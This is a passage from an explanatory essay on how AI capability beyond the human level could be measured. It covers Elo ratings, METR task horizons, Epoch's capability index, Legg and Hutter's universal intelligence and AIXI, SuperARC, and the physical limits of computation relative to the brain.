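
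Standard deviations also don't determine whether the answer is 2.6 or 25. It is 2.6 if each standard deviation adds the same amount of output, and 25 if each one multiplies output by the same factor.

In their 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, the same forecasters also measure machines by the workforce they could replace. A "superhuman coder" is as productive as a company's programmers would be if there were 30 times as many of them, all as good as the best one and working 30 times faster. People and hours have a true zero, so multiples of them make sense. But this unit can't measure a machine whose ideas no number of programmers would ever have.

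A related unit is uplift, which is how many times faster research goes with an AI than with people alone. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland, one of the forecasters, said that a machine that would speed up today's research a millionfold might make very little progress if the field were already close to the best possible algorithms. Uplift therefore depends on the stage of research as well as the machine, so multiples from different years aren't comparable. His interviewer, Daniel Filan, added that uplift has become hard to measure because researchers no longer want to work without AI just for a comparison.

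### Elo ratings

Contests offer a unit that doesn't depend on how much people vary. The physicist Arpad Elo devised the rating system that chess federations use. If one player's rating is *d* points higher than another's, the stronger player's expected score per game is:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

A win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. With a 400-point lead, the power of ten is 10^(−1), or 0.1, so the expected score is 1/1.1, or about 91 per cent. With a 750-point lead, the expected score is 98.7 per cent.

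| Lead in rating points | Points scored for each point of the opponent | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.8 | 64% |
| 400 | 10 | 90.9% |
| 750 | 75 | 98.7% |
| 1,200 | 1,000 | 99.9% |

A human champion who played 100 games against a program rated 750 points higher should score about 1.3 points, for instance by drawing two or three games and losing the rest. In 2020, the best program's lead over the record human rating was only slightly smaller than this.

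Elo ratings can keep rising above the highest human rating because machines can play each other. Like IQ scores, however, they have no true zero, so a program rated 3,600 is not 1.25 times as good as a player rated 2,880. The meaningful multiple is the stronger player's odds of winning, which grow tenfold with every 400 points of difference in rating.

The formula also works only among players who are connected by games, directly or through shared opponents. Grandmasters and programs have rarely played each other on equal terms since 2006, when the program Deep Fritz beat the world champion Vladimir Kramnik. Adding 100 points to every program's rating would not change the formula's predictions for games between programs.

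Measuring the gap with new games between people and programs would take many games. If the gap is 750 points, the human should score 1.3 points in 100 games, and if it is 850 points, 0.7. Distinguishing the two would take roughly 800 games, assuming the human gets every point from draws. A chain of matches through progressively weaker programs could measure the gap with fewer games, because the formula lets odds multiply. If A outscores B ten to one and B outscores C ten to one, A should outscore C a hundred to one. But people and programs make different kinds of mistakes, so a weakened program that performs at grandmaster level against other programs may do better or worse against an actual grandmaster.

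Rating points in one game are also not comparable with points in another. A player who wins 60 per cent of games against a rival, with no draws, leads by about 70 points. If the same two players instead play matches of 101 games each, the better one wins about 98 per cent of the matches and leads by about 675 points, although neither player has improved. A long game in which many small advantages add up will therefore produce larger rating gaps than a short one that luck or a single mistake can decide.

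And most intellectual work has no opponent. Two machines can compete to design a better vaccine, but somebody then has to judge the designs.

### The length of tasks a machine can finish

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures them by the length of the tasks they can complete. It gives the same tasks, mostly in programming, to machines and to skilled people, and records how long the people take. A machine's success rate usually falls as the tasks get longer, and METR fits an S-shaped curve to it:

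chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here *t* is the time a skilled person needs for the task, β sets how steeply the curve falls, and *h* is the 50 per cent time horizon, the length of task at which the machine succeeds half the time. If *h* is 16 hours and β is 0.5 (an invented value), the machine completes 80 per cent of one-hour tasks and 20 per cent of 256-hour tasks. These hours measure how long a skilled person would take, and the machine may need only minutes.

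METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives a time horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in 2025. A correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent. In May, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks, so the test can measure time horizons only up to about two working days.

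Measuring longer horizons is expensive. A hundred tasks that each take a person a year would require a hundred person-years of skilled work before anyone tested a machine, and more if METR wanted several people to try each task. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, worried in the 2025 forecast that METR would basically have given up measuring horizons by 2027.

Human times can also hide how hard a task is. On AXRP, Filan gave the example of tasks that only one person in 10,000 can do, and that take that person an hour. A machine that completed 30 per cent of them would be far better at them than people in general, but its 50 per cent horizon would be less than an hour, because the times come from people who succeeded. Lifland would prefer to ask how long a typical professional would take if allowed to keep working until the task was done, trying every possible approach if necessary.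 He accepted that few people fail in METR's tests. Kokotajlo also noted that the people METR timed on longer tasks tended to be more skilled, and that a quirk of the curve-fitting can lower a machine's horizon when it gets better at some of the tasks.

### What would a horizon of a thousand years mean?

At 2,000 working hours a year, a thousand-year task takes two million hours, or 25 careers of forty years. Going from 16 hours to two million takes about 17 doublings. At one doubling every four months, a recent pace mentioned in the AI Futures Project's forecast, a machine would do that in less than six years.

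What it would then be able to do is much less clear, because nobody has finished a thousand-year task alone. A thousand people could put in the same number of hours in a year, but that isn't the same task if each step depends on the one before. We can't get a time from unsolved problems either. If a hundred mathematicians have each spent a year on a conjecture without success, settling it may take another month or another thousand years.

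Kokotajlo thinks the natural meaning of a thousand-year horizon is that you would do better to use a machine for coding tasks much shorter than a thousand years and to hire a person for much longer ones. People would then still have the advantage on a ten-thousand-year project, but it is hard to think of a skill that would explain this. Lifland's intuition is that going from 100-year to 500-year tasks requires fewer new skills than going from one-minute to five-minute tasks. A machine that can plan, notice its mistakes and change course over a century probably has most of the skills it needs for five centuries.

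The forecasters therefore expect the horizon to become infinite eventually, when a machine outperforms people at tasks of every length. It would be infinite whether the machine was slightly or vastly better than people, so the time horizon, defined this way, can measure how close a machine is to the human level but not how far beyond it.

The horizon can grow past a thousand years without any special event if it is treated simply as a point on a fitted curve. But even people who rely on horizons find them hard to interpret. Kokotajlo wasn't sure whether a machine that could replace a company's programmers would need an 80 per cent horizon of one month or of 100 years, which differ by a factor of 1,200.

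### Joining many benchmarks into one index

A single benchmark can distinguish between models only for a short time, because early models fail nearly all of its questions and later ones answer nearly all of them correctly. The research group Epoch AI addresses this by combining many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method. They give each model a capability *C* and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope α, and look for the values that best reproduce the known scores:

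score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(*C* − *D*)))

This is nearly the Elo formula, with benchmarks as the opponents. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50 per cent on it. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. An old model and a new one can be compared even if they have no benchmarks in common, as long as models in between share some benchmarks with each.

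GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. The scale's zero is the difficulty of WinoGrande, a test of common sense, but a different zero or a unit twice as large would fit the data equally well. *GPT-6 Astra*, a page Epoch AI published in September 2026, puts that model at 167 on the rescaled public index, where GPT-5 has about 150. Because the zero is arbitrary, this doesn't make it 11 per cent more capable. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which uses a similar estimate to track the price of AI services, also has a capability scale with an arbitrary zero and unit.

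Ho and colleagues suggest two ways to make the numbers mean something. One is to count in jumps from GPT-4 to GPT-5, which is easy to picture for anyone who has used both. It is harder to picture what a model two jumps further on could do. The other is to convert capability into a time horizon, using a formula fitted to METR's results:

time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69*C* − 4.58)

The formula gives just under four minutes for GPT-4 and about three hours for GPT-5, close to METR's own values. Solved for capability, it gives about 6.3 for a horizon of a thousand years, which is only three and a half GPT-4-to-GPT-5 jumps above GPT-5. The formula probably stops holding before that point, since it is based on models with horizons of a few hours at most. If it did hold, a few more jumps of that size would produce a machine that can do 25 careers' worth of work in a single task.

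The index also needs questions that the best models still get wrong. If a model answers everything correctly, any sufficiently high capability fits its scores, just as a student with full marks could be slightly or hugely better than the exam required. Ho and colleagues have the opposite problem with the newest benchmarks. So few models do well on them that the estimated difficulties are very uncertain and probably too high. The room at the top is shrinking quickly. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*

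The index includes only AI models. Epoch AI could enter a person's benchmark scores as if they came from another model, but a single number would describe most people badly. A physicist might do very well on the physics questions and no better than chance on the law questions. Models have the same problem to a lesser degree. Claude models did better on a programming benchmark than their overall capability predicted, and Gemini models did better than predicted on a benchmark that involves images.

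### Tying difficulty to shares of humanity

A different approach is to rate questions by what they demand. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) present 18 scales for doing this, covering abilities such as logical reasoning, knowledge of natural science and understanding other minds. Each scale runs from 0 to "5+", with a description and three sample questions for every level. The language model GPT-4o used the scales to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, and its ratings agreed well with those of five people on a sample. Zhou and colleagues call the result ADeLe, for "annotated demand levels".

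A model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time, on questions whose demands on the other scales are no higher. Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct has an ability of 4.3 in natural science and correctly answered 62 per cent of the questions used for this estimate. Adding many copies of the hardest questions would lower its average to below 40 per cent, but its ability would still be 4.3. Testing new models wouldn't change its ability either, because the estimate uses no other model's results, whereas an IQ score changes with the population used for comparison.

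To connect these levels with people, *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) proposes estimating *p*, the share of the world's population that would answer a question correctly, and defining its level as:

level = −log_B(*p*)

The base *B* sets how much rarer success becomes with each level. With a base of ten, everyone alive could answer a question at level 0, and one person in 1,000, or eight million people, could answer one at level 3. At level 5, 80,000 people could, and at level 9, eight could.

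This scale has a true zero, a question that everyone can answer, but it measures how rare success is. A thousand times fewer people can answer a level 6 question than a level 3 question, but that doesn't mean it takes twice as much intelligence. Success can also be rare only because few people have the relevant knowledge. A question about the bus timetable of a small town in Estonia would get a high level, although anybody could learn the answer in a minute.

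The share is hard to estimate because the people who take tests aren't typical of humanity. The method uses a language model to adjust for this. With a base of ten, a tenfold error in the estimate moves a question by a whole level, and such errors are easy to make when the true share is one in a million.

At about level 9.9, only one person on Earth could answer the question. If nobody can answer it, *p* is zero, and the logarithm of zero has no finite value. The population scale therefore ends at the best human, as IQ does.

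ADeLe's written scales could in principle go further, because they describe the question rather than the people who can answer it, but for now they don't. According to *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026), "5+" stands for every demand above the highest sample questions, so it covers both a question slightly too hard for the scale and one far beyond any human. Zhou and colleagues mention that later versions could include questions at level 7 or 8 for more powerful systems. Somebody would have to write those questions and recognise that they belonged at those levels.

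Other proposals cap their scores, so they cannot measure how far a machine exceeds the cap. Chojecki (2025), in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, scores systems from 0 to 1 on ten properties, such as planning and memory, and counts anything above 1 as 1. If the top of a scale is set at the performance of a team of experts, as the scale allows, a machine twice as good as the team and one a thousand times as good would both score 1.

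### Testing when nobody knows the answers

Benchmarks usually have an answer key, and the people who write it make mistakes. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (June 2026) accompanied a revision that addressed errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), OpenAI examined 138 problems from that programming benchmark that models often failed, and in at least 59.4 per cent of them the automatic tests rejected correct solutions. A machine that is better than the people who wrote a benchmark loses marks for correct answers wherever they made a mistake, and only somebody who can follow its reasoning will notice.

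Lifland told AXRP that people are giving up on creating benchmarks because very hard ones are so difficult to make.

An examiner can test a machine on some kinds of question without being as good at them as the machine. For example, anyone with a computer can multiply two large prime numbers and ask a machine to find them from the product. The examiner knows the answer without being able to work it out, and can make the problem harder by choosing longer primes. The SuperARC test also needs no human answer keys, because it measures how well a system can compress and predict sequences. But nobody knows how to set a negotiation problem the way the prime problem is set, by starting with a good peace treaty and working backwards to the negotiation that would produce it.

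Mathematicians can also set problems they have not solved, provided a computer can check the proof. Genewein and colleagues list hundreds of mathematical manuscripts produced in a single batch among AI's recent achievements. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, many with proofs written in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*, OpenAI acknowledged that the results without such proofs could contain errors. Experts would have to check those results themselves.

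If a machine produces a verified proof of an open problem, it has done something people hadn't done, but the proof doesn't show how far ahead of them the machine is. The problem may have needed one trick that everybody had overlooked, or ideas that people wouldn't have found for centuries. A problem's difficulty is mostly a guess until somebody solves it, and a clear proof can make it look easy afterwards.

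In other fields, experiments or later events can show whether an answer is right. A laboratory can test whether a molecule binds to a protein, and an examiner can compare two forecasts with the next day's weather to see which was better. These tests stay fair at any level of ability, but they take as long as the events do. Testing a machine's advice on a thirty-year pension policy may take thirty years, and even then the examiner will see only what happened under the policy that was chosen.

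If real-world results take too long to arrive, people can judge the answers by how convincing they look. This works badly when the best answer looks wrong, as AlphaZero's plan did to the grandmaster who called it "not natural". It also rewards a machine for being persuasive. A second machine could judge the answers, but someone would then have to test that machine.

Examiners can still look for contradictions. If a machine gives White a 70 per cent chance of winning a chess position, it should give Black the same chance when the colours are reversed. If it gives 60 per cent instead, the examiner knows that at least one answer is wrong without having to know which. Such checks can expose a superhuman machine's mistakes, but passing them proves little, because a program that gave both sides a 50 per cent chance in every position would also pass.

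## The theoretical maximum of intelligence

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's measure of universal intelligence needs no human test-takers, opponents or answer keys, and it has a highest possible score. It therefore gives one answer to how far beyond humans an agent could get with unlimited computing power.

### An average over every computable task

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, condensed many definitions of intelligence into one: "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". In their set-up, each time the agent acts, the environment returns an observation and a reward, a number that shows how well the agent is doing. The task could be playing chess, with a reward for winning, or running a shop, with a reward for profit. The total reward in any environment can't exceed 1.

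An agent's score is its weighted average reward over all the environments a computer could simulate. There are infinitely many of these, so they can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter measure an environment's complexity, K, by the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it, and they halve its weight for every extra bit:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, the sum runs over all computable environments μ, and V is the total reward the agent can expect in each one.

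Suppose there were only three environments, with invented program lengths, and two agents, a quick learner and a specialist in one board game.

| Environment | Shortest program | Weight | Learner's reward | Specialist's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same button always pays | 2 bits | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Alternating between two buttons pays | 3 bits | 0.125 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| A board game | 10 bits | 0.00098 | 0.1 | 1.0 |

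The learner scores 0.225 + 0.1 + 0.0001, or about 0.325, and the specialist about 0.176. A plain average would put the specialist slightly ahead, 0.63 to 0.60. Legg and Hutter similarly rank Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, below a very simple program that just records which actions have led to reward.

They justify the weights by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8, but its next number is 58. Intelligence tests count 10 as the right answer, and the weights likewise favour agents that expect simple patterns.

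### AIXI, the agent with the highest score

In 2000, Hutter had already described the agent that maximises this score and named it AIXI. AIXI assumes that its environment is computable and that simpler environments are more likely, and it needs a rule for weighing early rewards against later ones.

To predict what will happen next, AIXI considers every program that could be producing its observations and drops those that conflict with what it has seen. Each program's starting weight halves with each extra bit of length. These weights are called Solomonoff's prior, after Ray Solomonoff, who published the idea in 1964. If the shortest program for the even numbers had 20 bits and the one for the longer formula had 50, AIXI would favour 10 over 58 by 2^30, or about a billion, to one.

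To choose an action, AIXI works through every possible future, including its own later choices, and picks the action with the highest expected total reward. With two possible actions and two possible responses at each step, there are about a trillion possible futures over just 20 steps. Genewein and colleagues explain that AIXI tries an unfamiliar action when it expects the information to increase its later reward, and stops exploring once it is sure enough.

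AIXI has the highest expected reward averaged over all environments, but a less intelligent agent can still beat it in a particular one. In an example from Legg and Hutter, a stranger lays out twenty ten-dollar notes and asks "Yes or No?" about each. Saying yes wins the note, so by the 13th any sensible player says yes, but the stranger shoots anyone who says yes to that one. A player not intelligent enough to have noticed the pattern might say no and survive.

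No computer can run AIXI exactly. Some programs run forever without producing anything more, and Turing proved that no general method can identify them all. A computer can therefore never be sure that it has counted every program that fits the observations. It can approximate AIXI, and the approximation improves with more computing time, but Genewein and colleagues note that brute-force versions need very rapidly growing computing power to improve steadily.

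### How few mistakes a learner can make

Suppose an unknown program of K bits produces a sequence of zeros and ones. A predictor using Solomonoff's prior gives this program a weight of 2^(−K) and always guesses the digit with more total weight behind it. Each wrong guess removes at least half of the remaining weight, because the programs that predicted the wrong digit drop out. The weights add up to at most 1 at the start, so at most 2^(−*n*) is left after *n* mistakes. The true program never drops out, so at least 2^(−K) always remains, and the predictor can't make more than K mistakes. Leike and Hutter (2015) give the same bound in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*. If the shortest program that produces the sequence has 100 bits, the predictor makes at most 100 mistakes, even if the sequence never ends.

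Solomonoff proved a more general bound in 1978, for sequences with an element of chance. If *m* is the predicted probability that the next digit is a one and *p* is the true probability, then:

expected sum of (*m* − *p*)² ≤ (ln 2 / 2) × K ≈ 0.35 K

For a process with a 100-bit description, the sum of squared errors can't exceed about 35. An error of 0.1 in the probability adds 0.01, so the predictor could be that far off for only about 3,500 digits in total.

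No other learner could do much better than Solomonoff's predictor on all problems. A program that prints the results of 100 coin tosses and then zeros forever can be written in little more than 100 bits. Since nobody can predict coin tosses, every learner will make about 50 mistakes on average, and Solomonoff's predictor is guaranteed to make no more than roughly twice that many. Better thinking can reduce the data a learner needs only so far, because the learner still needs enough data to distinguish the true rule from the alternatives.

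People may be very far from this limit. A short program with a secret 200-bit key can produce digits that look like coin tosses to any human. Over a million digits, a person would guess wrong about 500,000 times. If the program and its key took up 2,000 bits, Solomonoff's predictor would guess wrong at most 2,000 times, however long the sequence continued. But it would do this by considering all 10^60 possible keys, and physical limits may keep any real machine from doing anything similar.

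### A small difference in score can hide a large one in ability

The weights of all environments add up to at most 1, and no reward exceeds 1, so no agent can score above 1. If a person scored 0.5, AIXI could score at most twice as much. In the three-environment example, a perfect agent would score 0.376, only 16 per cent more than the learner. A machine could be "a thousand times smarter" than humans on this scale only if humans scored 0.001 or less.

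Nobody knows what humans would score on Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence. Legg and Hutter expect people to do well in extremely simple environments, but find it hard to guess how they would do in others, because much of the brain is specialised for processing human sensory information. They suggest that some learning algorithms might not score far below humans.

A low ceiling on the ratio would still allow large differences in performance on the tasks people care about. If the learner in the example went from 0.1 to a perfect 1.0 at the board game, its total score would rise by less than 0.3 per cent. The effect is far more extreme with realistic program lengths. A billion tasks, each with a shortest program of at least 1,000 bits, have a combined weight of less than 10^(−292). If one agent were perfect at all of them and another got no reward from any, and the two did equally well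 at everything else, their total scores would differ by less than this.

An agent much better at complex tasks would probably also do better at some simpler ones. Complexity is also different from difficulty. A short program can create a hard problem, and Legg and Hutter point out that a very complicated world can be easy if it gives the full reward whatever the agent does. The ceiling on the total score doesn't limit how far a machine could outperform people at medicine or engineering.

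The score also doesn't measure how much computation an agent uses. An agent that looked up every answer in an impossibly large table would score as well as one that worked the answers out. Legg and Hutter accept this because they want to measure what an agent achieves, and they regard efficiency as a separate question. The maximum score is therefore not a guide to what anyone could build.

### The choice of universal machine

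An environment's complexity, K, depends on the computer that runs the programs, because a task that is short to describe in one programming language may be long in another. Any universal machine, meaning one that can run every possible program, can imitate any other using a translator program, so switching machines changes K by at most the translator's length. This matters little for prediction, where a 100-bit translator adds at most 100 to the limit on mistakes. But the same 100 bits can change an environment's weight by a factor of 2^100, or about 10^30.

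Leike and Hutter showed that a bad prior can stop AIXI from exploring. For any fixed, computable behaviour, such as always pressing the left button, they could construct a prior that gives most of its weight to a world where any agent that departs from that behaviour gets zero reward forever. With this prior, AIXI keeps pressing the left button unless it expects almost no reward from doing so. It never discovers whether the punishment is real, because pressing the left button gives no evidence about what the right one does.

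If the scoring then uses a more ordinary prior, this AIXI can get close to the lowest possible score. Any computable behaviour, however stupid, can get arbitrarily close to the highest score if the prior is chosen to suit it. Leike and Hutter concluded that the score is "entirely subjective".

Legg and Hutter had noticed a milder form of the problem and proposed allowing only simple reference machines. They expected that switching between these would make little difference to highly intelligent agents. That seems plausible, since the damaging priors are contrived. But nobody has found a principled way to pick the simplest machine, and Leike and Hutter did not expect one soon. There is a highest score for any reference machine, but how far humans fall below it depends on which machine one chooses.

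### Irrelevant tasks and an agent outside its world

*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in many environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Legg and Hutter could answer that some preference among environments is unavoidable. With infinitely many environments, the weights have to shrink eventually, and if every possible pattern were equally likely, an agent could learn nothing about the future from past observations. This is a reason to favour simplicity in some way, but it doesn't show that the weight should halve with each additional bit of complexity.

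A related objection is that most computable tasks, such as pressing a button after every prime-numbered flash of a lamp, interest no one. Genewein and colleagues suggest limiting the measure to tasks of current or future human interest, or giving those tasks more weight. A strict limit would invalidate many of the proofs about AIXI. They also accept that a specialised system may beat AIXI on a particular set of tests, though with the same training data AIXI would eventually win as the set became broader. The best possible agent for human purposes may therefore not be AIXI.

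AIXI also can't model a world that contains AIXI, because it considers only computable environments and is not itself computable. It therefore can't properly represent the possibility that someone will damage the machine it runs on, or that it is playing against another AIXI. Every real machine is part of the world it acts in, so this is a serious gap in the theory. Genewein and colleagues report that Meulemans and colleagues (2025) have extended the framework to agents that reason about worlds containing themselves and other universal agents.

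### Why powerful predictors must be complex

AIXI's definition takes only a few lines, which might suggest that a short, elegant program could come close to it. Legg ruled this out for prediction in his 2006 paper *Is There an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*

His argument starts with any predictor that a computer can run. A second program can run that predictor and output the opposite of each binary digit it predicts. The predictor gets every digit of this sequence wrong. The second program is only slightly longer than the predictor, because it consists of the predictor plus an instruction to output the opposite digit. So every predictor fails on some sequence that is barely more complex than itself. To learn every sequence that a program of up to a million bits can generate, a predictor must itself be about a million bits long.

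This counts against finding superintelligence in a page of code, but it doesn't stop programs from reaching the human level. The human genome has about three billion letters, each worth two bits, so it holds at most 750 megabytes, and much larger programs are common. A simple learning algorithm can also become complex by learning from data. Length alone doesn't make a predictor good, but Legg also showed that for any level of complexity there is a computable predictor that learns every sequence up to that level. With enough memory and time, real machines could therefore keep improving at learning complex sequences without ever reaching a best predictor.

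### SuperARC

Nobody can calculate universal intelligence exactly, so a test has to approximate it. Legg and Veness did this in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) by testing learning algorithms in environments made from short random programs. An earlier test, José Hernández-Orallo's C-Test, asks people or machines to continue sequences of known complexity. One of the easier sequences is a, d, g, j, where the answer is m.

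SuperARC applies the theory to language models. Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues, in *SuperARC*, which Nature Communications published in June 2026, argue that understanding data means finding a short program that reproduces them. In the main version of the test, a model sees a short sequence of zeros and ones and has to give a formula that generates it. The researchers sort the correct answers into three types. A copy just prints the sequence, a position list says where the ones are, and anything else counts as a real formula. The score is:

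φ = *c*₁*s*₁ + *c*₂*s*₂/10 + *c*₃*s*₃/100

Here *s*₁, *s*₂ and *s*₃ are the shares of real formulas, position lists and copies among all answers, and each *c* measures, from 0 to 1, how well the corresponding answers compress the sequences.

| System | Real formulas | Position lists | Copies | Wrong | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The researchers' own method | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1.000 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.042 |
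| Claude 3.5 | 6% | 14% | 0% | 80% | 0.033 |
| ChatGPT-4o-Mini | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0.008 |
| ChatGPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude 4.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.000 |

The method first runs an enormous number of tiny programs and records what each one prints. It then cuts a longer sequence into blocks, looks up the complexity of each distinct block and adds these values together, plus a small amount for repetitions. A block that occurs eight times adds its own complexity plus three bits, because log₂ 8 is 3.

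Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues conclude that language models are far from superintelligence and that newer versions often do worse. Hector Zenil, who led the team, agreed in Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026) that developers are optimising their models for human-centred tests.

The scores are weak evidence for a decline. Printing a short string of digits takes no insight, and ChatGPT-4o-Mini did it every time, so it is hard to believe that ChatGPT-5.2 can't. The newer models may have looked for a rule and got it wrong, which scores zero, whereas copying the string gets a small score. Copying is sometimes the right answer by the theory's standard, because most random strings have no description shorter than themselves.

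The perfect score at the top of the ranking isn't very informative either, because the method that earned it also supplies the measure of complexity, and Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues say that it gets full marks by design. The models did considerably better on sequences of whole numbers. The researchers attributed this to memorised formulas and based the main ranking on binary sequences alone. Their suspicion is reasonable, but the models may simply be better at finding patterns in ordinary numbers.

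Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues acknowledge that a system could excel at SuperARC and still lack common sense or social intelligence. Zenil told Nautilus that he takes superintelligence to mean flawless abstraction and prediction wherever prediction is possible, which no human could achieve. The ranking includes no human scores, so it can't show how far people fall short of that standard or whether any of the models had outperformed them.

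## How much room physics and computation leave above the brain

AIXI needs unlimited computing power, but every real machine has a finite supply of energy, matter and time. So does the human brain, which runs on about 20 watts, about as much as a dim light bulb. Physics allows a machine to do far more computing than a brain, although most of that extra computing is probably out of reach in practice. It is harder to say how much ability the extra computing would bring.

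### How much computing a brain does

In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) measured computing power in floating-point operations per second, or FLOP/s. A floating-point operation is one step of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers, with the numbers written in a computer's version of scientific notation.

Carlsmith's main method estimates the brain's computation by counting the signals that pass through its synapses. A brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, and each passes on a signal about 0.1 to 1 times a second, for a total of 10^13 to 10^15 signals a second. Carlsmith allows 1 to 100 floating-point operations per signal, including those needed for learning at the synapse, which gives a range of 10^13 to 10^17 floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s).

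Joe Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to match a person's abilities, and less than 10 per cent likely that a computer would need more than 10^21. He is a philosopher by training, and the 30 or so experts he consulted disagreed with each other. Learning is one of the largest uncertainties. The neuroscientist Konrad Kording suggested that the brain may also learn by adjusting its ion channels, which far outnumber its synapses. That would raise the estimate.

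These figures estimate how much computing would be enough with the right software, and the minimum could be much lower. A pocket calculator multiplies better than any person with a tiny fraction of the brain's computing, and a better design might likewise do physics better than any person with far less computing than the brain uses. However, a real machine that matches these figures might still fall short, because Carlsmith assumes enough memory and internal bandwidth, which real machines often lack.

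Hardware on this scale has existed for years. By 2020 a $10,000 graphics chip could perform about 10^14 FLOP/s, and the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku about 4 × 10^17. Forecasters have long used such comparisons to predict when human-level AI would arrive. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted it for 2010, and in 1999 he revised the date to 2040. Around 2000, Shane Legg and the inventor Ray Kurzweil each predicted the late 2020s. The AI Futures Project thinks this method has a surprisingly good record, but now prefers to extrapolate from benchmarks.

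### The energy needed to erase a bit

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer found a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information:

minimum energy = *kT* ln 2

Here *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin, and *T* is the temperature. At a room temperature of 300 kelvin, the minimum is 2.9 × 10^−21 joules per erasure. One joule is therefore enough for about 3.5 × 10^20 erasures, and 20 watts, or 20 joules a second, for about 7 × 10^21 a second.

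*Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), by the physicist Seth Lloyd, explains why erasing information from a computer's memory produces heat. The basic laws of physics never destroy information, so an erased bit has to go somewhere else. It ends up in the random motion of molecules, which is heat.

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) assumes that each arithmetic operation takes in two eight-bit numbers and outputs one, which erases eight bits, and rounds this up to ten to allow for intermediate steps. If each operation erases ten bits, a machine at Landauer's limit could do 7 × 10^20 FLOP/s on the brain's 20 watts.

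| Hardware running on 20 watts | FLOP/s | Compared with a brain at 10^15 |
|---|---|---|
| The best chips of 2025 | 2 × 10^14 | 0.2 times |
| The same technology, 200 times more efficient | 4 × 10^16 | 40 times |
| Landauer's limit | 7 × 10^20 | 700,000 times |

The last multiple rises to 70 million if the brain does 10^13 FLOP/s and falls to 7,000 if it does 10^17. Landauer's limit also applies to the brain, which can't erase more than about 7 × 10^21 bits a second. This is one reason Carlsmith doubts that anyone would need more than 10^21 FLOP/s to match the brain.

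Landauer's limit overstates the room that engineers can use. It applies to erasing a bit slowly under ideal conditions, and faster erasure takes more energy. A bit stored with so little energy would also flip by chance as surrounding molecules jostled it, so ordinary computers use enormous numbers of electrons per bit. The limit also leaves out the energy needed to move data along wires.

Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu estimate in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* that CMOS, the transistor technology in nearly all present chips, could become 50 to 1,000 times more efficient. Forethought uses a factor of 200, which gives the middle row of the table. Reaching Landauer's limit would require chips about three million times more efficient than today's, and nobody knows which technology could provide most of that improvement.

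### Computing without erasing

Landauer's limit applies only when a machine loses information. An AND gate, a basic part of every computer, takes two bits and outputs 1 only if both are 1. When it outputs 0, nobody can tell which of the three possible pairs went in. A reversible gate avoids this loss by keeping both inputs and writing the answer into a third bit.

In 1973 the physicist Charles Bennett showed that any computation can be done in reversible steps. The machine works out the answer, copies it, and then runs backwards to clear its scratch memory without erasing anything. In principle, this means there is no minimum energy for each operation.

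In practice, reversible computing needs more steps and more memory than ordinary computing, and it gives off little heat only when it runs slowly. Correcting random errors still requires erasing bits. Engineers have built small prototypes, so reversible computing is a reason not to treat Landauer's limit as final, but it can hardly be relied on.

A machine can also use more than the brain's 20 watts. A data centre that fed one gigawatt to chips like those in the table's first row would do 10^22 FLOP/s, as much as ten million brains at Carlsmith's central figure. Forethought estimates that energy available on Earth could support about 100,000 times as many AI chips as in 2025, and that capturing all the Sun's output would multiply that number by another billion. Energy supply therefore leaves more room above the brain than chip efficiency does, at least until something replaces CMOS.

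### The ultimate laptop

In 1962, the mathematician Hans-Joachim Bremermann proposed a limit that doesn't depend on heat. He combined *E* = *mc*² with quantum mechanics and concluded that a kilogram of matter can process at most *c*²/*h*, or about 1.4 × 10^50, bits a second.

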